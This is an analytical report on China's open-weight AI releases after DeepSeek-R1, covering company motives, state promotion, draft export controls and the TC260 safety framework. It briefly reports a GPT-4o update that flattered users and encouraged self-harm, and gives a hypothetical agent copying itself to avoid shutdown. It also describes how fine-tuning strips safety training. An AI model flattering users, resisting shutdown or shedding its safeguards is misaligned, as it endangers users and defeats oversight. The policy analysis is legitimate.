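# China's open-weight AI strategy after DeepSeek and its tension with frontier safety agendas

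## Open weights, DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese bodies that work on AI safety

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output, so that anyone can download and run it. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a capable open-weight model called R1. Most other leading Chinese developers released open-weight models over the following year, and the Chinese government promoted the practice at home and abroad.

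In the same period, researchers in China and elsewhere were drawing up plans to limit the most serious dangers of advanced AI. Many of those plans rely on the developer being able to watch how people use a model, restrict who uses it, and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. A developer who publishes the weights can no longer do any of these things. Chinese institutes, standards bodies and companies therefore had a reason to change how they handle dangerous models. Whether they did so between 2025 and December 2026 is easier to establish than whether open release was the cause.

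### What a downloader receives

People use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, through an app or an application programming interface (API), while the model itself stays on the company's computers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) explains that an open-weight release lets people download the model's trained numbers, or weights, and, with enough hardware, run the model privately and customise it. The files usually come with a licence and the code needed to run them. Users can work offline, alter the model and pass on the altered copy without the developer knowing.

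These releases rarely include the training data or training code, so specialists prefer to call most of them "open-weight" rather than "open source". Chinese policy texts generally use *kaiyuan* (open source) for open weights as well as shared code, tools and developer communities.

The two kinds of access overlap. DeepSeek runs its own website and API for R1, and outside hosting firms sell access to Chinese open models from their own servers. Those firms' customers use a hosted service, but the host, not the developer, decides which filters to apply and what to record.

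### Why publication matters for safety

A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. A company can stop distributing an open-weight model, but it cannot remove or change the copies already on other people's machines. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

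A company's service-side safeguards, meaning the filters and monitoring it runs around its hosted model, do not cover copies of the model that other people run. A hosted service can check who its customers are, block suspicious requests and dangerous answers, and close accounts. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can easily switch them off. The developer also cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace particular cases back to their source, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, and Z.ai, a company that publishes open weights, produced the framework together.

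That leaves whatever caution the developer has trained into the model itself, which fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can weaken. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse, say, a request for help in making a nerve agent. This training adjusts the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and other work in which attackers prompted the model to write those examples itself. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident too.

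Researchers have tried to build refusals that cannot be removed this way, so far with little success. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described techniques that attackers could reverse with fewer than 100 training examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make this harder to do. They see more promise in keeping dangerous material out of the training data, because knowledge a model never learned is hard to elicit. Some experiments with this method sharply reduced models' knowledge of subjects relevant to biological weapons, but a filtering attempt on gpt-oss proved ineffective. Nobody yet knows how well the method would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

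How much this matters depends on who can use a large model. Running and fine-tuning the biggest ones takes substantial hardware and expertise, and Tse and colleagues accept that at the frontier the danger lies mainly with well-resourced groups. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites an engineer at Z.ai who went further, arguing that publication changes little because most people lack the computing power to use the models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and the one actor that has it, the United States, already has stronger models.

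That answer is fair about casual users and about Washington, but less convincing about a criminal group with money to rent servers. Nor does every attacker need to know how to strip a model's refusals, because one skilled team can do it and upload the result for others. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated.

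### Frontier risk, misuse risk, loss of control and marginal risk

Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly through cyberattack, chemical or biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For example, a model might be able to break into an electricity company's network and shut it down. Misuse risk is the part of frontier risk that comes from people using a model to do harm, for example by asking it to explain a step they keep getting wrong when trying to grow a pathogen. Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably correct or stop. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to another machine when its operators try to shut it down, and keep working there.

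Releasing a model's weights mainly affects the risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse because they find no substantial evidence that open-weight models are more prone to it than closed ones, though they would add it if such evidence appeared. So if a Chinese safety document gives more space to loss of control than its predecessor did, that may show growing concern about AI, but it is weak evidence of a reaction to open weights.

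Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If a new open model writes convincing phishing emails, but last year's downloadable models write them just as well, the marginal risk is close to zero. If the new model is the first downloadable one that can find unknown flaws in banking software, the marginal risk may be large.

Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks.

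Judging a release by the marginal risk it adds is sensible, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. A closed model with the same skills is a fair comparison only if a criminal could get past its filters and account checks to obtain the help. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that risk can also accumulate, since several releases can each add a little and together add a lot. A developer who always publishes slightly behind the frontier could pass the marginal test every time while the total risk kept rising.

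### DeepSeek-R1 and the releases that followed

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek (2025) announced it as the equal of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and released the code and weights under the MIT License. This licence, among the most permissive in software, lets anyone use, alter and sell the work, and forbids no specific uses. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained to imitate R1, allowed customers to train other models on the output of its API, and opened its own hosted version the same day.

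R1's licence was less restrictive than that of DeepSeek's V3, released only a month earlier. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that V3 came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. The range of sizes also mattered, because R1 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and needs a data centre's equipment, while the smallest of its six imitations has 1.5 billion and fits on a laptop.

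Other companies followed within months. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, released its Qwen3 family on 29 April 2025 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Moonshot AI, a start-up, released Kimi K2 on 11 July under a modified MIT License that requires the largest commercial users to credit the model. Z.ai, a Tsinghua University spin-out also known as Zhipu, released GLM-4.5 on 28 July under the unmodified MIT License. MiniMax, another start-up, released M2. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts M2 among the milestones of the months after R1. Hugging Face is the American platform on which most developers publish open models.

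Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models before R1. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models well before 2025, and many Chinese laboratories had begun by building on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. R1 changed the minds of companies that had kept their best work closed, including Z.ai. It probably also influenced the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models. Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. But ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back the weights of Qwen3-Max to sell access through its API.

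Users adopted the models quickly. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives much larger shares because it tracks only about 1,500 prominent language models. In its data, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, about 56% of all those tracked, and American models had 723 million.

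Qwen accounts for most of that, with 942 million downloads. It is also the most common base for derivatives, the new models that people make by adapting an existing one. Its share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, 27,000 on Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek.

These figures give a rough idea of how far Chinese models have spread, but little idea of how many people hold a dangerous one. Automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly inflate the counts, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download. More importantly, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. These small models are cheap and useful, but people don't expect frontier risk to arise from them.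 Among large models, the Chinese lead is much less clear. DeepSeek's V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 drew well below the usual number of downloads for their size, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b drew many times more.

### Why the companies opened their models

Li Zixuan, director of product and generative AI strategy at Z.ai, gave the podcast ChinaTalk an unusually frank account of the company's motives in autumn 2025. The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* has the full conversation. Li first cited the wish to contribute to research, then business motives.

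One motive was reputation. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the company learned from R1's success that it could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API and partnerships. Cheung and Wang quote him as saying, "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Z.ai needed recognition in the United States first, because that helps sell software in China. Chinese technology media follow what well-known Silicon Valley figures say about models, and Chinese business customers consider a supplier's standing abroad.

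Another was distrust. Li said American customers "just don't accept your API" because they want their data to stay in the United States. They may still use a Chinese model if they can run it on their own chips or through an American host. Some Chinese companies are just as wary of sending data to an outside supplier, and Li said they ask for DeepSeek, which any contractor can install on their premises.

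Openness made Z.ai's paid products harder to sell, because customers kept asking what they offered that the free version lacked. The company responded with faster service, extra tools and a subscription for programmers. Li said about half of its overseas revenue came from the United States.

The idea that scarce computing power pushes Chinese companies toward openness comes mainly from outside analysts, and Li did not give it as a reason. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of the computing power of the United States. A company short of computing power may build a good model but be unable to serve everyone who wants it. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand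 had exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company draw on the machines of every firm that hosts the model. Chan added that the chip restrictions do not fully explain the turn to openness, which seems right, since Li described Z.ai's decision without mentioning them.

The state had its own reasons, including technological self-reliance and influence in developing countries. Neither its reasons nor the companies' had much to do with safety, and the pace of release in 2025 reflected that. Li said Z.ai waited several hours between finishing a model and publishing it, enough time for "some evaluation" and the launch materials. When asked about users who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, Li said "we need to chase first" and that Z.ai would turn to the problem once its models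 performed as well as GPT-5.

### The Chinese bodies that work on AI safety

Five organisations produce much of the Chinese work on frontier risk, and they stand at very different distances from the government.

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework, the main national document on AI risks. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds models and studies frontier risk. According to Hugging Face, it has put growing effort into evaluation tools since R1. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

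Concordia AI is the furthest from the state. It describes itself as an independent social enterprise and writes risk frameworks with partners, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai. Its publications are good evidence of what Chinese specialists propose and what a company is willing to publicly endorse, but they are not government policy. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in the future of open release.

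None of the five bodies is a regulator. Their recommendations may shape later rules or companies' habits, but do not by themselves stop anyone from uploading a model.

### What a change would look like

Open release could have changed how China treats misuse risk, its norms for releasing models, and how its institutes and companies evaluate them.

Measures that still work after someone downloads a model would be stronger evidence of a change in the treatment of misuse than general warnings about bad actors, which appear in almost every AI policy document. For example, a developer might keep dangerous material out of the training data, or a standards body might set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, or place duties on the platforms that host altered copies.

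Li's figure of several hours is a convenient baseline for judging changes in release practice. A company would have moved far from it by holding back weights until it had tested for dangerous capabilities, giving trusted security researchers early access, or declining to publish a particular model because of what it could do. The motive has to be visible, though. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in order to sell it, which gives safety researchers little reassurance.

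Evaluation is the most technical of the three. The usual safety test gives harmful requests to a model as its developer released it and counts the refusals. But an attacker can train an open model to stop refusing. To account for this, evaluators would need to remove the refusals themselves, test what the model can then do, and compare that with what people can already get elsewhere.

Even a clear change in all three areas would not show that openness caused it. Chinese models became much more capable over these two years, and closed American models raised many of the same fears about hacking and biological weapons. A rule that treats open and closed models alike is more likely to be a response to capability. A rule that applies only to published weights, or is justified on the grounds that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, is much better evidence that openness was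 the cause.

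## Government promotion of open source and the limits placed on it

The Chinese government called for open-source AI years before DeepSeek-R1, usually while also calling for security. In 2026 it drafted export controls that apply to publishing weights, although the draft restricts open release less than most other ways of transferring a model abroad.

### Open source and security in the same texts

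The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. Graham Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Google paper that began the research behind today's language models had appeared only days earlier, so the plan's drafters could not have known where that research would lead. They meant open development and shared advances across the technology sector. Officials now also use the phrase for open weights. Because the phrase predates R1, its appearance in a document from after January 2025 does not show that R1 prompted its use.

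The Chinese government issued two AI plans within eight months of R1's release. The law firm HSF Kramer summarises the first, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, as promoting open-source platforms and large models together with ethical and safety governance. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy and society by 2035. Cheung and Wang quote its promise to help countries of the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities. These broad goals give companies little guidance on whether to release a model that is both useful and dangerous.

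Xi Jinping gave open source its most prominent endorsement on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the day before. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes the speech in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Xi urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

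Webster disagrees with observers who took the line on open source as proof that China would keep publishing weights whatever the risk. The first of Xi's four views on international AI development concerned openness and shared benefit, but the second was about risk awareness and keeping AI "secure and controllable", and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Xi had paired development with security in much the same way in 2014, and China's main regulation on generative AI gives the two equal emphasis. Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a promise of *anquan* may refer to rogue AI, hacking or political stability.

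Speeches and plans like these are decent evidence of intent. After July 2026, a company that wanted to publish its weights and a ministry that wanted to restrict publication could both cite the same speech by the country's leader. Speeches and plans are poor evidence about research, for which papers, test results and release records are better sources. A call for measures against loss of control is not evidence that any laboratory has built them, and an institute that studies biological weapons risk may have started that work long before the speech, or for other reasons.

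### Why the state supports open release

Cheung and Wang explain the government's support mainly by China's shortage of computing power. In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese counterparts together invested less than $40 billion. A country that cannot match that hardware can still publish its models and let developers around the world improve them. The shortage may be less pressing than it was. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the analyst Alvin Wang Graylin describes it as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", because Chinese laboratories have reorganised around it. One drawback is the engineering time they need to adapt models to Chinese chips.

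Open weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to run leading models well. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that ties developers to its chips, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. The United States can restrict chip sales, but it has much less control over this kind of software work.

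A third reason is independence from foreign suppliers, which Cheung and Wang treat as a matter of national security. A ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may suddenly lose access. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner can still cut off the service. Only an organisation that holds the weights can run the model offline and fine-tune it on classified data. The fear of losing access became more concrete in June 2026, when the American government banned two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos. Fortune (2026) suggested that the ban might vindicate China's pursuit of technological self-sufficiency.

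The government also wants influence in developing countries. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed up as founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier to lend for development, but the new organisation mainly offers access to models that anyone can already download. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, carried a more cautious version of this argument, in which supplying the base that other countries build on brings influence that grows with time, but adopters diversify too widely for any one country to win outright.

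American law did little to restrict open weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the US government withdrew it before it took effect. Cheung and Wang write that Chinese legal scholars have noticed this gap.

Official texts state the aim of helping developing countries more plainly than the other reasons, which rest more on what analysts, scholars and company founders have said. Those other reasons fit the government's behaviour well, but the evidence does not show how much each influenced its decisions.

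State media have also argued that openness makes AI safer. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, did so in an article whose title translates as *What Is Going On with "China's AI Ban"?* (2026). Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips, but testing one for danger takes far fewer. Publishing the weights therefore lets universities, small companies and governments check a model that only a rich company could have built. This is an advantage, and outside researchers do find faults in open models, but by then the faulty model is already on other people's machines.

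### The Commerce Ministry's meetings with companies

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the talks had been held in private since June, covered both open and closed models, and included the state planning agency.

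The talks covered models the companies had not yet released, according to a later Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). CNAS notes that the options included barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

None of this was policy, and the meetings are publicly known only from press reports. According to Gradient Flow, the ministry had published no rule, and the one detailed scheme in circulation came from a scholars' roundtable. Moonshot still went ahead with the next big release after the talks, unveiling Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters report and uploading the full weights on 27 July.

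### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), computing clusters and information processing.

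Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* describes the older system that the catalogue belongs to. The system bans the export of prohibited technologies, requires the Commerce Ministry's approval for restricted ones, and lets companies export anything else if they register the contract afterwards. "Export" includes selling or licensing patents, transferring technical secrets and providing technical services.

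A company would first check whether its technology is on the list. In the magazine Nanfengchuang, Rong Zhihui sets out the criteria in an article whose title translates as *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026). The draft prohibits the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data law, and restricts models trained on "important data", the class below. It also restricts the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

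- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

According to Rong, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies by its rank. Separate thresholds apply to agent systems that can, with high reliability, coordinate at least 60 agents on a task or use at least 200 outside tools.

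Most of these criteria measure size, rank or commercial usefulness. The first two conditions would let through a 300-billion-parameter model unusually good at designing toxins, but not a huge, harmless one. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists two other entries that deal with misuse more directly: AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, which the draft would prohibit, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which it would restrict.

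The company would then ask whether its plans count as an export at all. The ministry's answer depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a restricted model, its explanation works out as follows:

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
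| Full installation on machines overseas | Export, so the company needs a licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud overseas | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| New open-source release | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |

Open source appears twice in the table. Kimi K3's published weights are outside the controls because the technology is already public. The weights of a future model of the same size would not be public before they were uploaded, so uploading them would count as exporting restricted technology. The company would need a licence, but the ministry intends to grant it automatically. The finance site JRJ (2026) published the ministry's full answers to reporters, in which a spokesperson said companies could generally export as soon as they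 had filed.

Closed models face more obstacles to export. Rong notes that ERNIE 5.0 cannot use the exemption for public technology because Baidu has not published its weights. Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install the model in a foreign customer's data centre, but could expect an automatic one if it published the weights for everyone. Frontier safety plans, by contrast, usually ask for more caution before publication. The draft suits a government that wants to keep valuable technology from leaving through private deals while still encouraging companies to publish.

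The entry on malicious code could change that, because licences, automatic or otherwise, are available only for restricted technologies, and a prohibited one apparently has no lawful route to a first open release. The ministry's explanation leaves unclear whether "AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code" covers only specialised hacking tools or also general-purpose models that do this well. If it covers both, the draft would bar the publication of some frontier models because criminals could misuse them. The narrower meaning seems more likely, since the ministry also said that the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export.

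### Registration in the meantime

To gather information before the new list took effect, the ministries have required companies since 16 October to register on a government website before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement covers selling the technology to foreign owners, licensing it for use abroad and making changes that put it under foreign control. It also applies to exports already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

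The form has questions about the exporter, recipient, destination, technology and its purpose, and expected price. These questions suit an ordinary sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient or destination and usually no price. The announcement includes no question about whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

Companies have nevertheless used the procedure for open releases. The state-run account Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Its report suggests that registration delayed the two companies by no more than a week, though the account has an interest in showing that the system works smoothly.

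Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December. Until one takes effect, companies must register, but the licences and prohibitions are still in draft.

### What prompted the draft

The ministry gave misuse as one reason for the AI entries. Its spokesperson said that tools for writing malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and might endanger both China and the rest of the world if non-state groups obtained them. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic's Mythos had recently shown how much AI could speed up cyberattacks, which alarmed Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. Mythos is a closed American model, so the alarm was about what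 AI could do, regardless of who published it.

Rong thinks a business dispute over Manus, a company whose AI agent became famous in spring 2025, did much to push China towards formal AI export controls. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus announced that the deal was off. The dispute had nothing to do with open weights, and the draft's rules on foreign ownership and control would apply directly to a similar case.

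Supporters of the draft in the Chinese press also talk more about protecting valuable technology than about preventing accidents. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan defends the controls as a way to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. The timing also supports this reading, since Yuyuan Tantian dates the start of the drafting to the first half of 2026, before Kimi K3 came out. The draft is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants to know what AI technology leaves the country and to be able to stop some of it, but much weaker evidence that open release changed how the government treats misuse.

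### Whether Beijing will restrict open weights

Cheung and Wang argued in August 2026 that Beijing was moving towards "tiered governance", under which basic models could be published freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. A scholar had proposed a similar scheme at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. The October draft partly supports their argument, since Chinese officials also describe it as tiered, but export law already sorted technologies into prohibited, restricted and free tiers. Cheung and Wang also expected a security review for frontier models, whereas the draft offers an automatic licence for open releases.

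CNAS had warned in July that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approached the frontier. Officials who want to allow some releases and stop others need a reliable way to measure danger, and if they misjudge a model, its weights soon spread worldwide. The draft's reliance on size and rank makes CNAS's warning look well founded. When the draft came out, CNAS called it a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, described the controls as "not the end of open weight" in the title of its 29 October issue.

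Concordia's reading is closer to what the draft would do now. CNAS may still prove right about the direction, because every new frontier release would have to pass through a formal ministry procedure. The ministry has promised to keep adjusting the catalogue, and a later version could replace the automatic licence with a real review.

Webster argued, also in August, that Beijing had not decided how to strike the balance, and the draft mostly supports this. Since the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials did not find the risk unacceptable. That is reasonable, but slow bureaucracy could also explain why the releases went ahead, and officials were already working on the controls when Kimi K3 came out.

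Webster doubts the common suggestion from foreign observers that the Communist Party will turn against open models once dissidents can use them to get around censorship. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China still has to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

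A cyberattack is a more plausible trigger. If criminals used a Chinese model to cause a disaster, China could suffer both the damage and the blame, and Webster recalls the recriminations over Covid. But a more capable model might not change officials' view by itself. China's networks were already vulnerable to foreign governments, and an attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model. A new model would add to the danger only if some group had everything else it needed and lacked only a better model than the ones it can already download. This is the marginal risk argument applied to China's own security, and officials would find it hard to judge with confidence whether such a group exists.

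A demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might also alarm the leadership, but officials would have options besides banning the publication of weights. They could decide it was enough to order companies to keep dangerous material out of the training data or to train models to refuse dangerous requests. For an open model, filtering the data would probably be more effective than refusal training.

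Finally, China may be counting on the United States to meet new dangers first. Webster cites a common view in Silicon Valley that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones, and several Chinese experts said American companies would probably be the first to encounter any extraordinary behaviour. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or demand specific fixes. This would work only if the American company noticed the problem and made it public, and Chinese officials acted before a Chinese developer uploaded a model with the same fault.

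## Three versions of the national AI Safety Governance Framework compared

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 1.0 came out four months before DeepSeek-R1 and did not list open models as a danger. Version 2.0, published eight months after R1, added them, and version 3.0 (September 2026) kept them. The advice on handling this danger changed much less, and TC260 does not seem to have turned any of it into a standard on publishing weights.

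### Who writes the framework and what force it has

TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how version 2.0 came about. TC260 released the text with the national computer emergency response centre, and the acknowledgements name research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Alibaba makes Qwen, the most downloaded family of open models, so a company whose releases the text raises concerns about also contributed to it. Alibaba's involvement might help explain why the remedies are mild, though there is no evidence that it asked for mild ones.

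The CAC also guided the drafting of version 3.0. TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre, along with research institutes and companies, according to the official notice on Xinhuanet, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026, title translated).

The framework is guidance and is not legally binding. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators may still use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Chinese legislation does little to make that guidance mandatory. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted that the autumn 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for AI developers and did not directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks.

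Parts of the framework gain more force when TC260 turns them into standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. Some of these, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary framework that NIST, the American standards agency, issued in January 2023, but they expect China to move from guidance to binding rules much faster.

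They also asked whether the framework was mainly diplomacy, since TC260 publishes an official English translation. They concluded that its main audience is Chinese, partly because version 1.0 had led to Chinese standards and partly because TC260 launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event. If they are right, the text is a reasonable guide to what officials might regulate next.

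The three versions differ on open models as follows:

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are open models a source of risk? | No. Open source helps to secure supply | Yes | Yes, and closed models have faults of their own |
| Harms linked to them | None specifically. Flaws in any base model can pass to models built on it | Flaws spread to adapted models; criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | People can remove safeguards; fixes cannot reach every copy |
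| Requests to developers and users | Developers keep weapons data out of training; the public chooses reputable products | Developers keep weapons data out and assess how flaws spread | Companies build safety into every stage; downloaders avoid certain prohibited acts |
| Grading of risk | Calls for grading, without set levels | Five levels, based on intelligence, application and scale | The same three factors |

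### Open source as a remedy in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) recommends sharing AI technology as open source to make China's supply of chips, frameworks and software more secure. Anyone may copy open-source software, so it remains available if a foreign supplier cuts China off. The document does not discuss what a criminal might do with a downloaded model.

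Version 1.0 did not connect open models with catastrophic misuse, although TC260 knew about both. Chinese companies were already publishing and adapting open models. The framework warns that AI could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that AI might one day escape human control. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported at the time that the framework included frontier risks.

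Two of its other points matter for judging the later versions. It says that developers often build on an existing model, so a security flaw in the original can pass to everything made from it. It also asks developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data, which is among the few safeguards that might still work after someone downloads a model. TC260 made this request before R1 existed, so its appearance in a later version is not a response to R1.

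### Version 2.0 and "malicious models"

Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 expresses much more concern about open models than its predecessor, and they attribute this to how quickly Chinese developers were releasing them. They call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

The framework describes two such risks. The first is that flaws in a base model can spread to the models that people adapt from it. Version 1.0 had already described this risk, but without singling out open models. For example, if a published model can be tricked into revealing its users' private data, a hospital, a school and a bank that each adapt it in good faith may all inherit the weakness without knowing it.

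The second risk, which comes from users, was new. Version 2.0 warns that open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". For example, a fraud gang could fine-tune a published model on thousands of successful scam messages without needing the developer's permission or passing any account checks.

Version 2.0 recognised a new kind of misuse but proposed nothing that would prevent it, because its countermeasure addresses only the first risk. TC260 recommends better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it would do little about the fraud gang, which does not need a flaw in the model.

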